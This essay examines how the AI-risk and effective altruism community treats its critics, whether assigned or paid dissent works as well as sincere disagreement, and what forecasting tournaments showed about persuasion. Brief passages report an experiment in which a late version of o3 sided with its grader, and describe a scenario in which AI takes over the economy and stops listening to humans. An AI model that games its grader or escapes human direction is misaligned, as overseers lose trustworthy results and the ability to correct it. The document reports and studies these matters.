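Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have given one of the most detailed accounts of criticizing the community from within. Their 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk", argues that the study of existential risk lacks a rigorous and safe method. They said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the work. The published version was their 28th. More than twenty people had reviewed the paper, and Cremer and Kemp had sought out around half of these reviewers because they expected them to disagree.

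Senior scholars privately warned Cremer and Kemp that anyone who criticized the leading figures of effective altruism might lose access to its funders, including Open Philanthropy. Some of these scholars also tried to stop their paper from being published. According to Cremer and Kemp, the more strongly reviewers identified with effective altruism, the worse they reacted. But they also wrote that many effective altruists had argued with them respectfully and improved the paper.

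Cremer and Kemp felt badly treated, and they were criticizing the field's methods more than the basic case for AI risk. They didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. But even mistaken fears can silence people, since a researcher who expects to lose a grant may never write the paper and find out whether the funder objects. Cremer and Kemp said that many people had thanked them privately for publishing what those people wouldn't have dared to write.

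Will MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear what they had been through and offered to help fund thorough criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Contests for criticism followed, but it is unclear whether people argue as well for a prize as they do from conviction.

Some of the pressure comes before anyone has an objection to publish. The newcomer who wrote *How I failed to form views on AI safety* had read two of the standard books and taken an introductory course, but still found it hard to say what she thought. She was also afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, so she avoided making up her mind. Someone in that position might go along with the group or quietly leave without ever writing a critique.

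Sempere felt pressure from people in his circle, who seemed to expect him to accept Soares's argument that Carlsmith's method was biased, but he wanted to give it only some weight. He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he suspected that social incentives were a cause. But these people may instead have heard better arguments there, or moved because they were already becoming more worried.

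Sempere was especially critical of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking and, until 2019, a summer camp where he had helped. He quotes a co-founder who had left and who wrote that the workshops had the aim, usually hidden, of scaring people about AI risk. A commenter who had attended two workshops replied that neither had seemed dishonest, and that stories about CFAR conflicted. Sempere treated his experience as a reason to lower his own estimate and didn't expect that reason to apply to everyone.

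A more systematic academic study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), describes four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, Ahmed and colleagues noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that everyone would end up thinking alike. Even prizes for criticism can therefore bring people into the community's way of thinking.

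A summary of the research from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a culture that "fuses" moral convictions with claims about knowledge. In such a culture, people may take a disagreement about probabilities as a sign that someone doesn't care whether humanity survives. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe how the culture works, not to count how many skeptics it drives out. A study of that would have to record what newcomers believe and compare how many of the worried and unworried are still around a few years later.

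### Barnett's praise and departure

Matthew Barnett went from inside critic to outsider without changing his main objection very much. In 2023 he described a future in which AI gradually takes over the economy, people retire and hand over power, and the AI systems' values slowly drift until the systems stop listening to humans. He called this somewhat likely and very bad. He later said he should have distinguished AI taking power by force, which he considers wrong, from people handing it over legally and peacefully, which he thinks will probably be good or at least neutral. His later view challenges the last step of the case for AI risk.

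He made arguments like this for years on the Effective Altruism Forum, and members praised him for it. Each December, a member called JWS posted tongue-in-cheek awards in *JWS's Shortform* (2023). The 2024 awards named Barnett one of two forum posters of the year, although JWS had often thought his views couldn't be right. JWS also said Barnett's posts had led to one of the biggest changes in JWS's own thinking that year. The year before, JWS had praised Thorstad's blog, and another member had agreed that Thorstad's work was valuable whether or not his views were correct.

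In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that many people in the community had relied on for data about AI progress. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that the director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor". A critic later accused the founders of inventing clever justifications for doing something evil.

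Barnett won an award for his arguments and a few months later helped found a company to speed up automation. The harshest reaction came after he helped found the company. His case is therefore better evidence that the community tolerates disagreement more easily than people who act on it than that it punishes people for criticizing the argument. One commenter wrote that working with people who worry less about AI is only worthwhile if they don't use what they learn to speed it up. An Epoch employee replied that this attitude would create an intellectual bubble.

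The dispute also shows why the most committed skeptics are hard to keep. If Barnett is right, faster AI progress could save billions of lives through better medicine, and he would be wasting his time writing forum posts for people who want to slow it down. When he left, he became an outside critic with a commercial interest, which makes insiders less willing to trust him. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, stayed, though he said during the dispute that he too had become more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more.

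JWS, who gave out the awards in the 2024 list, wrote there that they identified with effective altruism less than they had for a long time. Earlier that year, JWS had argued with a grantmaker who thought the movement was doing harm but stayed in his position, partly because of what he called "evaporative cooling". The phrase means that when the critics who most want change resign, those who remain agree with each other more, much as tea cools when its hottest molecules escape. The grantmaker objected that people had responded to his criticism by downvoting his comment and suggesting that he resign. JWS called this a fair point and withdrew a downvote, but questioned whether any movement should let someone who wants it to disband decide where its money goes.

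Insiders have also made an effort to publicize doubts. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that had argued for work on AI, published an interview of more than two and a half hours about Garfinkel's objections. He told Lempel and colleagues that he would want the arguments analyzed much better before he felt comfortable urging people to leave other good work for AI. Most of these examples, good and bad, concern people prominent enough for others to notice how they were treated. There is no such record for someone who attended three meetings, found the argument silly and never came back.

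### Has anyone really looked for the other side?

The commenter who defended CFAR also doubted that skeptics had put in too little effort. People may have spent more time arguing against AI risk than for it, the commenter wrote, but they had done so less deeply. Someone trying to win an argument at the office or write a newspaper column finds different objections from someone who works on the question full-time. This concedes much of Sempere's complaint, which was that nobody had worked on the other side with the same dedication.

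The same commenter had a better point about diminishing returns. By 2023 people had been debating AI risk for so long that they would have missed few important considerations, even if ten times as much effort had gone into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons not to. That is probably true of ordinary flaws, but less so of flaws that rest on a shared assumption.

The commenter also argued that society puts more pressure on people to dismiss AI risk than the community puts on them to accept it. Machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and the commenter had needed time and talks with friends to think about the idea clearly. This may well be right, but such pressure doesn't cancel out the selection Sempere described. If the idea sounds ridiculous to most people, even more of them will leave at the first step.

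The Samotsvety discussion contains the best reply to its own argument. One of the forecasters recalled the large collections of answers to creationists that defenders of evolution had put online. Hardly anyone who thinks evolution is nonsense becomes an evolutionary biologist, so the field is as one-sided as Christian apologetics, yet its conclusion is right. Selection therefore can't show that a group is wrong, only that its agreement and its success in debate are weaker evidence than they seem.

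Biologists have much evidence that doesn't depend on who chose to study the subject, such as fossils and DNA that anyone can examine. Sempere suggested looking for similar evidence about AI by checking whose ideas best predict progress and by trying the latest models. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with o3 is useful for the same reason. Someone who thinks the debate is absurd can repeat the experiment on another model and see whether that model also sides with its grader.

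Some of this evidence has gone against the people who left. The discussion's examples of sensible people who might have dismissed AI risk early on included neuroscientists who thought larger neural networks would never have the relevant abilities, and machine learning engineers who thought progress was slow. Progress since 2023 has made both reasons look much weaker. Sempere's own 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070 also looks too low now. But the examples also included policy experts who expected people to handle AI safely by default. Their objection depends on how companies and governments behave, and people who study them have plenty of other subjects to work on.

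## Does assigned or paid criticism work as well as sincere dissent?

If skeptics of AI risk tend to leave before they know the arguments well, the people who stay could assign someone to argue the skeptics' side, or pay for criticism. John Stuart Mill would have considered this second best. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people who can't answer the other side's reasons have no grounds for preferring their own opinion. He thought they need to hear those reasons "from persons who actually believe them", not just from their own teachers, who state the objections in their own way and supply the refutations too. But where an important truth has no real opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilled devil's advocate could invent.

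A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a view, whatever they believe. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to collect everything against a candidate for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it asked Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard him and decided his argument was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), and suspects that Hitchens still made the Church examine the evidence more carefully.

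Mill's view combines two claims. The first is that people work harder to find and present strong arguments for positions they believe. The second is that listeners think harder about an argument when they know the speaker believes it.

### Identical arguments, with and without conviction

Nemeth and her colleagues at Berkeley published two experiments on the second claim in 2001. In one, four people separated by partitions discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and all of them initially favored less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the researchers had written them in advance.

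In some groups, all the messages agreed with the participant. In others, one person argued for a much higher award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate, and the arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favor of the position they already held.

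Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, asked whether it helps if the devil's advocate happens to believe the assigned position. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the researchers typed in the same script every time. The groups differed only in what they knew about the dissenter:

- The dissenter believed the position and nobody had assigned it.
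- The dissenter was a devil's advocate whose own opinion nobody knew.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate who was known to disagree with the assigned position.
- The dissenter was a devil's advocate who was known to agree with it.

Participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. They came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent than after any version of devil's advocacy. The devil's advocate who believed the position they argued did no better than the other two. Nemeth argues that people treat someone in an assigned role differently because there is no point in trying to change the mind of a person who is acting. An assigned critic also doesn't show the courage of someone who disagrees with the group unprompted.

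Because the researchers wrote the arguments, these experiments don't test Mill's other claim, that believers find better arguments. They also don't show that sincere dissent leads to better decisions, because there is no correct award for pain and suffering to compare against, and a longer list of creative solutions isn't necessarily better, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues pointed out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006).

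Real disagreement also did better in an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether groups of three mainly sought information that supported the option they preferred. In some groups everyone initially favored the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real dissent reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did, and one important reason was its effect on the group's confidence.

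### A problem that nobody can solve alone

To test whether disagreement improves decisions, researchers need a problem with a right answer that group members don't already know. Psychologists use a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which each member gets only some of the facts that point to the right answer, so nobody can find it alone.

In the version by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, with seven good attributes and three bad ones. The others each had four good and six bad.

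No student saw all the attributes. For each of candidates A, B and D, every student saw all four good attributes but only two of the six bad ones, and each student saw a different two. For candidate C, every student saw all three bad attributes, one good attribute that the other students also saw, and two good ones that no other student saw.

| Candidate | What one student sees | What the three know together |
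|---|---|---|
| A, B or D | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Each student's share of the facts makes C look like the worst of the four. In trials of the material, 62 of 71 students chose C when they had all the facts, but only 9 of 83 did when they had one student's share. A vote before the discussion would therefore usually produce the wrong answer. Discussion often fails too, because people mention facts everyone has more often than facts only one person has, and they favor facts that support their own choice.

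In the main experiment, students studied their information, gave it back and wrote down which candidate they preferred. The researchers used these preferences to form the groups. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew things the others didn't. The table shows how many of the 135 groups chose C.

| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
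| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three have all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups did better when their members disagreed, even if no member initially preferred the right candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, the members told each other whom they preferred and chose that person without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

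A single dissenter was about as useful as a three-way split, with success rates of 44% and 43%. Disagreement among wrong views raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, and having a supporter of C, the right choice, raised it by another 36. The 19-point effect is less certain because it was only just statistically significant. The researchers couldn't randomly assign students to prefer C, so those who preferred her from the start may have differed from the others in some way.

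Everyone in this experiment was sincere, so we can't tell from it whether an assigned critic would have done as well. If most of the benefit comes from having someone defend the right answer, a devil's advocate who happened to be assigned that answer might provide much of the same benefit.

### The evidence in favor of devil's advocates

Older research was more favorable to assigned critics. Valacich and Schwenk summarize more than twenty years of it in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*. They report that groups did better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice, as did groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which someone criticizes the original plan and also argues for a rival one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk in support of the same conclusion, but suggest that these techniques may work partly because they give a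 discussion more structure.

These findings are compatible with Nemeth's because a devil's advocate may be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's first experiment raises the possibility that a devil's advocate makes people more one-sided, but it measured their thoughts, not their decisions.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups given a hidden profile also made better decisions with a devil's advocate than in free discussion. But the groups with a devil's advocate had more personal friction, which might make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues cautioned that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is better hidden.

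But real disagreement sometimes doesn't help. Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the original hidden-profile experiment in 1985, with groups of four. When all the members had all the facts, 83% of groups found the best answer. When the facts were distributed so that members should favor the same wrong option, 24% did. When they were distributed to divide members between two wrong options, only 12% did, so conflict didn't help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this was a poor test of disagreement, because Stasser and Titus tried to create it by giving members different facts, and members didn't always form the opinions those facts were supposed to produce. But in a 2002 study by some of that team, groups with a lone dissenter still solved only 5% of hidden profiles, compared with none for groups that agreed.

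Assigned and sincere dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing option. Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. The role may give a real minority a hearing it wouldn't otherwise get.

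### From half an hour in a laboratory to years in print

Most participants in these experiments were strangers who talked for less than an hour, whereas critics of AI risk arguments may spend months on an essay, and their opponents can reread it, check its claims and reply years later. A reader with time to think may depend less on the surprise of meeting someone who disagrees.

But laboratory experiments may understate the value of sincerity. Nemeth gave all her dissenters the same script, whereas a critic in the real debate has to find the arguments. Someone who thinks the basic case for AI risk is wrong has a reason to keep looking after the obvious objections fail, while a devil's advocate can stop once the assignment is complete. If Mill was right that people do their utmost for arguments they believe, the sincere critic's advantage should grow over the years, and a scripted experiment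 can't detect it.

The hidden profile is a useful comparison because the knowledge needed to judge AI risk is also spread among different people. An economist may know how slowly companies adopt new tools, a machine learning engineer may know which strange behaviors training tends to remove, and a historian may know how governments reacted to earlier dangers. Each fact might look minor to the person who has it. When these people meet, they will probably discuss the standard argument and objections, which they have all read. A devil's advocate from the same community can argue more forcefully but has no facts that the other members lack.

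The researchers had a right answer to compare with, as Knight and Leveson did for their programs. The AI risk debate has no such answer to compare with, so a group that argues for longer and mentions more facts may still reach the wrong conclusion.

### A contest for critics of effective altruism

In 2022, the effective altruism movement ran a contest for criticism of itself. *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) offered $100,000 in prizes for work that engaged critically with the movement's ideas or organizations, from fact-checks to philosophical critiques. The contest attracted 341 entries, and its judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. Several judges had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organizations that entrants criticized. Judges stepped aside when they noticed a conflict of interest.

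Only one of the three top prizes went to work on AI. Jennifer Lin won that $20,000 prize for her review of a well-known report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive. The report based its estimate on comparisons between the computing power AI might need and the computation done by brains and by evolution. Lin doubted that the AI designs of 2022 would become generally intelligent just by being made larger. She also doubted that evolution's total computation sets an upper limit on what AI would need, because reproducing evolution's success on a computer would require knowing what sort of programs to search through, and nobody knew how to specify that. Progress since 2022 has made the first doubt look much weaker. The second is still a good criticism of the report's reasoning, though it matters less now that forecasters can directly observe what AI systems do.

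The other top prizes went to Alex Bates, for work on how the charity evaluator GiveWell handles uncertainty, and to Lukas Gloor, for an essay on the ethics of creating new people. Thorstad received $1,000 for an essay on whether high estimates of existential risk support spending more to reduce it. The organizers also gave $1,000 to someone who wrote a comment defending the assumptions Thorstad had questioned.

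Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and effective altruism, objected that the contest took the movement's core assumptions for granted and encouraged people to soften their criticism. He wrote in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* that it was still worth holding, as long as nobody thought it had dealt with deeper criticism. Another prizewinner, Michael Nielsen, used the term "EA judo" for effective altruists' habit of answering a valid criticism by saying that it will help them do good more effectively. Whatever the criticism was about, it then seems to confirm the movement's ideas. Similarly, an insider can treat every flaw in the argument for AI risk as a chance to improve the argument, and never as a reason to worry less.

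Such a contest can miss a serious warning. One entry said that the movement depended heavily on a few very rich donors, especially Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that this gave people a reason to accept views that suited him. It won nothing, although a judge who had been unsure about it later listed it among other entries worth reading. The organizers announced the winners at the start of October 2022, and FTX collapsed the next month. The entry didn't predict the collapse, and with hundreds of entries, one was likely to look wise in hindsight. Still, many of the people who needed to take the warning seriously had benefited from his money or expected to.

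Outsiders who entered had a different problem. One judge, who read 170 entries, complained that nearly all the academic papers criticized an outdated version of the movement, from around 2015. The judge found dozens of new points in the entries but thought most people repeated the same few. The loudest online critics seem to have stayed away. Another judge observed that people who want a movement to disappear have little reason to help improve it, and liked the idea of a second panel of strong opponents.

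### A contest to change a funder's mind

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith and paid for the reviews of his report, ran a contest aimed more directly at AI risk. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) explained that Open Philanthropy wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. A panel of its own employees judged the essays by how much each one informed the panel's thinking. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043, or about the chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe.

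The contest received 135 entries, and Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists six winning entries, which shared $225,000. All six gave reasons to expect AI later or to worry about it less:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.
- Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly leap beyond people's control. Humans advanced quickly once they could pass on what they had learned, and training already keeps what an AI system learns.
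- David Wheaton argued that an AI would probably understand what its developers wanted before it was able to deceive them, and would then have no reason to develop a different goal.
- Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from how often roughly similar things had happened in the past.
- Michael Cohen argued that AI systems trained only to imitate people are probably safe.
- Alex Bates, who had also won a top prize the year before, argued that averages make the risk look higher than it probably is.

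The first of these essays relies on a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation:

r = δ + γg

Here δ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it; g is how fast they expect their spending to grow; and γ is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. For example, if δ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If people expect AI to make the economy grow by 20% a year, they have less reason to save, and the rate rises to 21%. If they instead expect AI to bring a 5% chance of extinction each year, δ rises to about 6% and the rate to about 8%. Long-term rates were far too low for investors to have expected either outcome soon. But investors can be wrong, and the rapid progress since then makes this essay less reassuring than it was.

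Bates started from Carlsmith's six premises. As an invented example, suppose you think each premise has a probability of either 20% or 80%, but have no idea which. Each probability averages 50%, so the average risk is 50% multiplied by itself six times, or 1.6%. But in a typical case, three premises have the high probability and three the low one, and the risk is only 0.4%. The average is higher because in one case out of 64 all six are high, and the risk is 26%. Someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety should still care about the average, but should perhaps spend part of the money finding out which case we are in.

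Højmark and colleagues' experiment poses a problem for Wheaton's argument, because the late version of o3 sided with its grader more than the early version did. This shows that a model can understand its developers' wishes without adopting them, though it isn't the same as hiding a goal from them.

The results are evidence that a funder worried about AI will also pay for conclusions that don't support its worries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, also reported a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had published a report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

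It is harder to say whether the contest changed anyone's mind. Under the rules, an essay could win by moving a judge's estimate or just by clarifying a concept. The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and Open Philanthropy didn't publish the judges' estimates from before and after. The FTX Future Fund had announced a stricter contest, whose largest prizes depended on how far an essay moved the fund's published probabilities, but the fund collapsed before awarding them.

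### Is a paid critic sincere?

A critic who is paid to say what they think is closer to Nemeth's sincere dissenter than to any of her devil's advocates. In her second experiment, even a devil's advocate who believed the assigned position had little effect, because the participants knew that someone had told the dissenter which side to argue. But people who entered the contests chose their own positions, and Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their honest opinions.

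Payment can still do harm in ways these experiments didn't test. Readers may discount an argument if they think the author wrote it for the money. Entrants also have a reason to choose objections they expect the judges to like, which favors flaws the judges already half suspect. At least three of the AI contest's eight winners were already known to its community. Pope had long argued with alignment researchers, Cohen had co-written a paper warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Bates was a previous winner. Such people know the arguments well, but a contest that mainly attracts them adds few critics from outside.

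Prizes also do little to stop skeptics from leaving the field. The forecasters who worried about missing skeptics thought someone would have to work on the objections for years. A prize of a few thousand dollars, which the critic may not win, pays for a few weeks of work at most. To keep a skeptic in the field, a funder would probably have to offer a salary and promise to keep paying it even if the skeptic became more skeptical.

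An insider can also try to become a sincere critic for a few days. Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* how the investment firm Finchwood Capital does this. After the firm has researched and chosen a stock, someone spends several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong, and then has to defend them under questioning. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent without finding someone who actually disagrees. She gave no figures on whether it improves the firm's results. The exercise may mainly affect the writer, who has to look for reasons instead of repeating familiar ones. Grace's list of sixteen objections was a similar exercise, except that she believed many of them.

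### AI systems as assigned critics

An AI system can play devil's advocate without risking friendships or a salary. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with groups predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a prediction from a simple AI program that was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier crimes, whom the researchers had left out of its training data. In some groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, argued against either the program's prediction or the majority of the group. Some versions only asked questions at the start, while others joined in the discussion.

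The chatbot that kept arguing against the program's prediction helped groups judge when to trust the program, although mostly for the kinds of defendants the program had been trained on. The versions that argued against the majority had no significant effect, which fits Nemeth's view that people don't reconsider their own opinion when they know the opposition is playing a role. People may find it easier to take an assigned critic seriously when it challenges a program's prediction rather than their own opinion.

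The groups with the most useful chatbot made the best predictions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. This is a reason for caution about *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which reported that people were more satisfied with their discussions when an AI system joined in. The study put 48 people in groups of three seniors and one junior, and the junior's pay seemed to depend partly on the seniors' approval. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, offered a counterargument after every eight messages. The rise in satisfaction was especially clear among the juniors, but the experiment didn't measure whether the groups decided well.

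*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes an AI system that mixes assigned and sincere dissent. A group member who is afraid to disagree can privately send the system an objection, which it rewords and presents as its own. This could help bring out the private doubts that Yudkowsky and others found surprising. But it also hides that someone in the group believes the objection, and Nemeth thinks that belief is what makes people reconsider. The researchers haven't yet tested the system on groups.

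Today's models are far better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o at producing objections, but a critic also has to know which objections matter. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested a related skill in "TASTE" by having models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...", two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

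With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score five points above or below 50%, so a score slightly below chance may be bad luck. But newer models show no sign of improving at this, even though they have become much better at mathematics and programming. An AI critic could therefore produce hundreds of objections to the case for AI risk and leave people to work out which ones are serious. The test also treats the experts' choice as correct. If those experts share a blind spot, a model without it would lose points for disagreeing with them.

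## Does studying the arguments closely turn outside critics into insiders?

People who know the case for AI risk well tend to be more worried about it. This could be because studying the argument changes people's minds, or because the people who study it already find it plausible.

A survey could find that experts who know the argument well are more worried either because studying it persuaded them or because worried experts were more likely to study it. Suppose 50 of 100 experts know the argument well, and 40 of those 50 are worried, compared with 10 of the other 50. If studying the argument persuades people, perhaps only 20 of the 100 were worried at first, and another 30 became worried by reading. If worried experts were just more likely to study it, 50 were worried all along, and 40 of them went on to read about it.

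To tell whether studying the arguments changes people's minds or mostly attracts and keeps people who already lean toward them, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they study, and keep track of those who drop out. They would also have to choose who studies, instead of relying on volunteers, and survey a similar group that doesn't study, because news about AI changes minds too.

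In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. But Field surveyed each expert only once, so the results can't show whether learning those concepts changed anyone's mind. They do show that concern doesn't require much study. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 57% agreed without having heard of the term. That statement is mild, though, and someone could agree with it because they worry about terrorists or hackers.

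### A tournament with too little arguing

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast well. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

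Some participants thought the tournament had involved little real argument. McCluskey (2023), a superforecaster, reported in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people might think recent AI progress was hype, and when he met some who did, he was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed. Another participant, Damien Laird, said that members of his team posted less and less as the tournament went on. A third said that they had often had conversations that changed both people's views, but perhaps never in a comment thread, and that they kept wanting to set up calls.

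AI was also only one of the tournament's many subjects, so a participant could finish without studying the case for AI risk closely. The result shows that a few months of occasional comments don't convert many people, but it is much weaker evidence about what close study would do.

### Eighty hours with the other side

The institute then tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. A journal version of the paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

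The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. The skeptics read a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group.

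| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Changes | 5 raised, 4 lowered, 1 corrected a typo | 6 lowered, none raised |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The project defined this more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the economy stays tiny for a million years. A future in which people live comfortably but have lost all power to AI wouldn't count.

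None of the eleven skeptics ended above 2%, so the project converted no one. But the sample is small. If this kind of study converted a fifth of such skeptics, a group of eleven would still have about a 9% chance of including no converts.

The concerned group's estimates moved further, but the project's arguments explain little of the change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were beginning to react. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because people were taking the risk more seriously or because regulation now looked more likely. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another now thought an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of the project's definition of catastrophe, and the last gave no reason. Without a similar group that followed the news but took no part in the debate, it is impossible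 to tell how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

Such small changes aren't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could run an experiment together, an option the forecasters didn't have because they disagreed about the future.

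### They understood each other fairly well

The result would be weak evidence about the argument if the skeptics had not understood it, so at the end of the project participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Each group's account of the other side's arguments mostly matched what that side wrote. For example, both groups said that skeptics think killing everyone is hard and that theoretical arguments need support from real cases. One skeptic, when presenting the concerned group's side, complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

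This is a simple version of the imitation game that Collins played with physicists, and the skeptics did well after about two weeks of full-time work. But a commenter on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the first argument on the original, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely.

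That omission may matter more than the rest of the list. Skeptics usually multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go wrong and got a small chance of catastrophe, while some concerned participants multiplied the chances of everything that would have to go right and got a small chance of survival. Soares had made the same complaint about Carlsmith's six premises. A person can repeat every argument for a high estimate and still start by assuming that things usually turn out all right.

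Some participants also felt misunderstood. Three of the concerned group were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach.

### Were the skeptics chosen to be stubborn?

The commenters also argued about what to conclude from the skeptics not being persuaded. One thought it counted heavily against the concerned group, because if careful people with good track records spend many hours on a long, complicated argument about the future and still aren't convinced, the argument probably isn't good enough. The commenter added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose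 little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

A participant replied that the researchers had picked these skeptics for their low estimates, so failing to convince them isn't the same as failing to convince superforecasters in general. The first commenter answered that the earlier tournament hadn't selected people this way, and that its superforecasters hadn't moved much either.

The objection is a good one if we want to know how persuasive the argument is to most people, but skeptics are the right people to test if we want to know whether study converts skeptics. These skeptics, however, had already been through the tournament. Anyone its debates had persuaded to go above 1% would no longer have qualified as a skeptic, so the second project started with people who had already resisted persuasion once.

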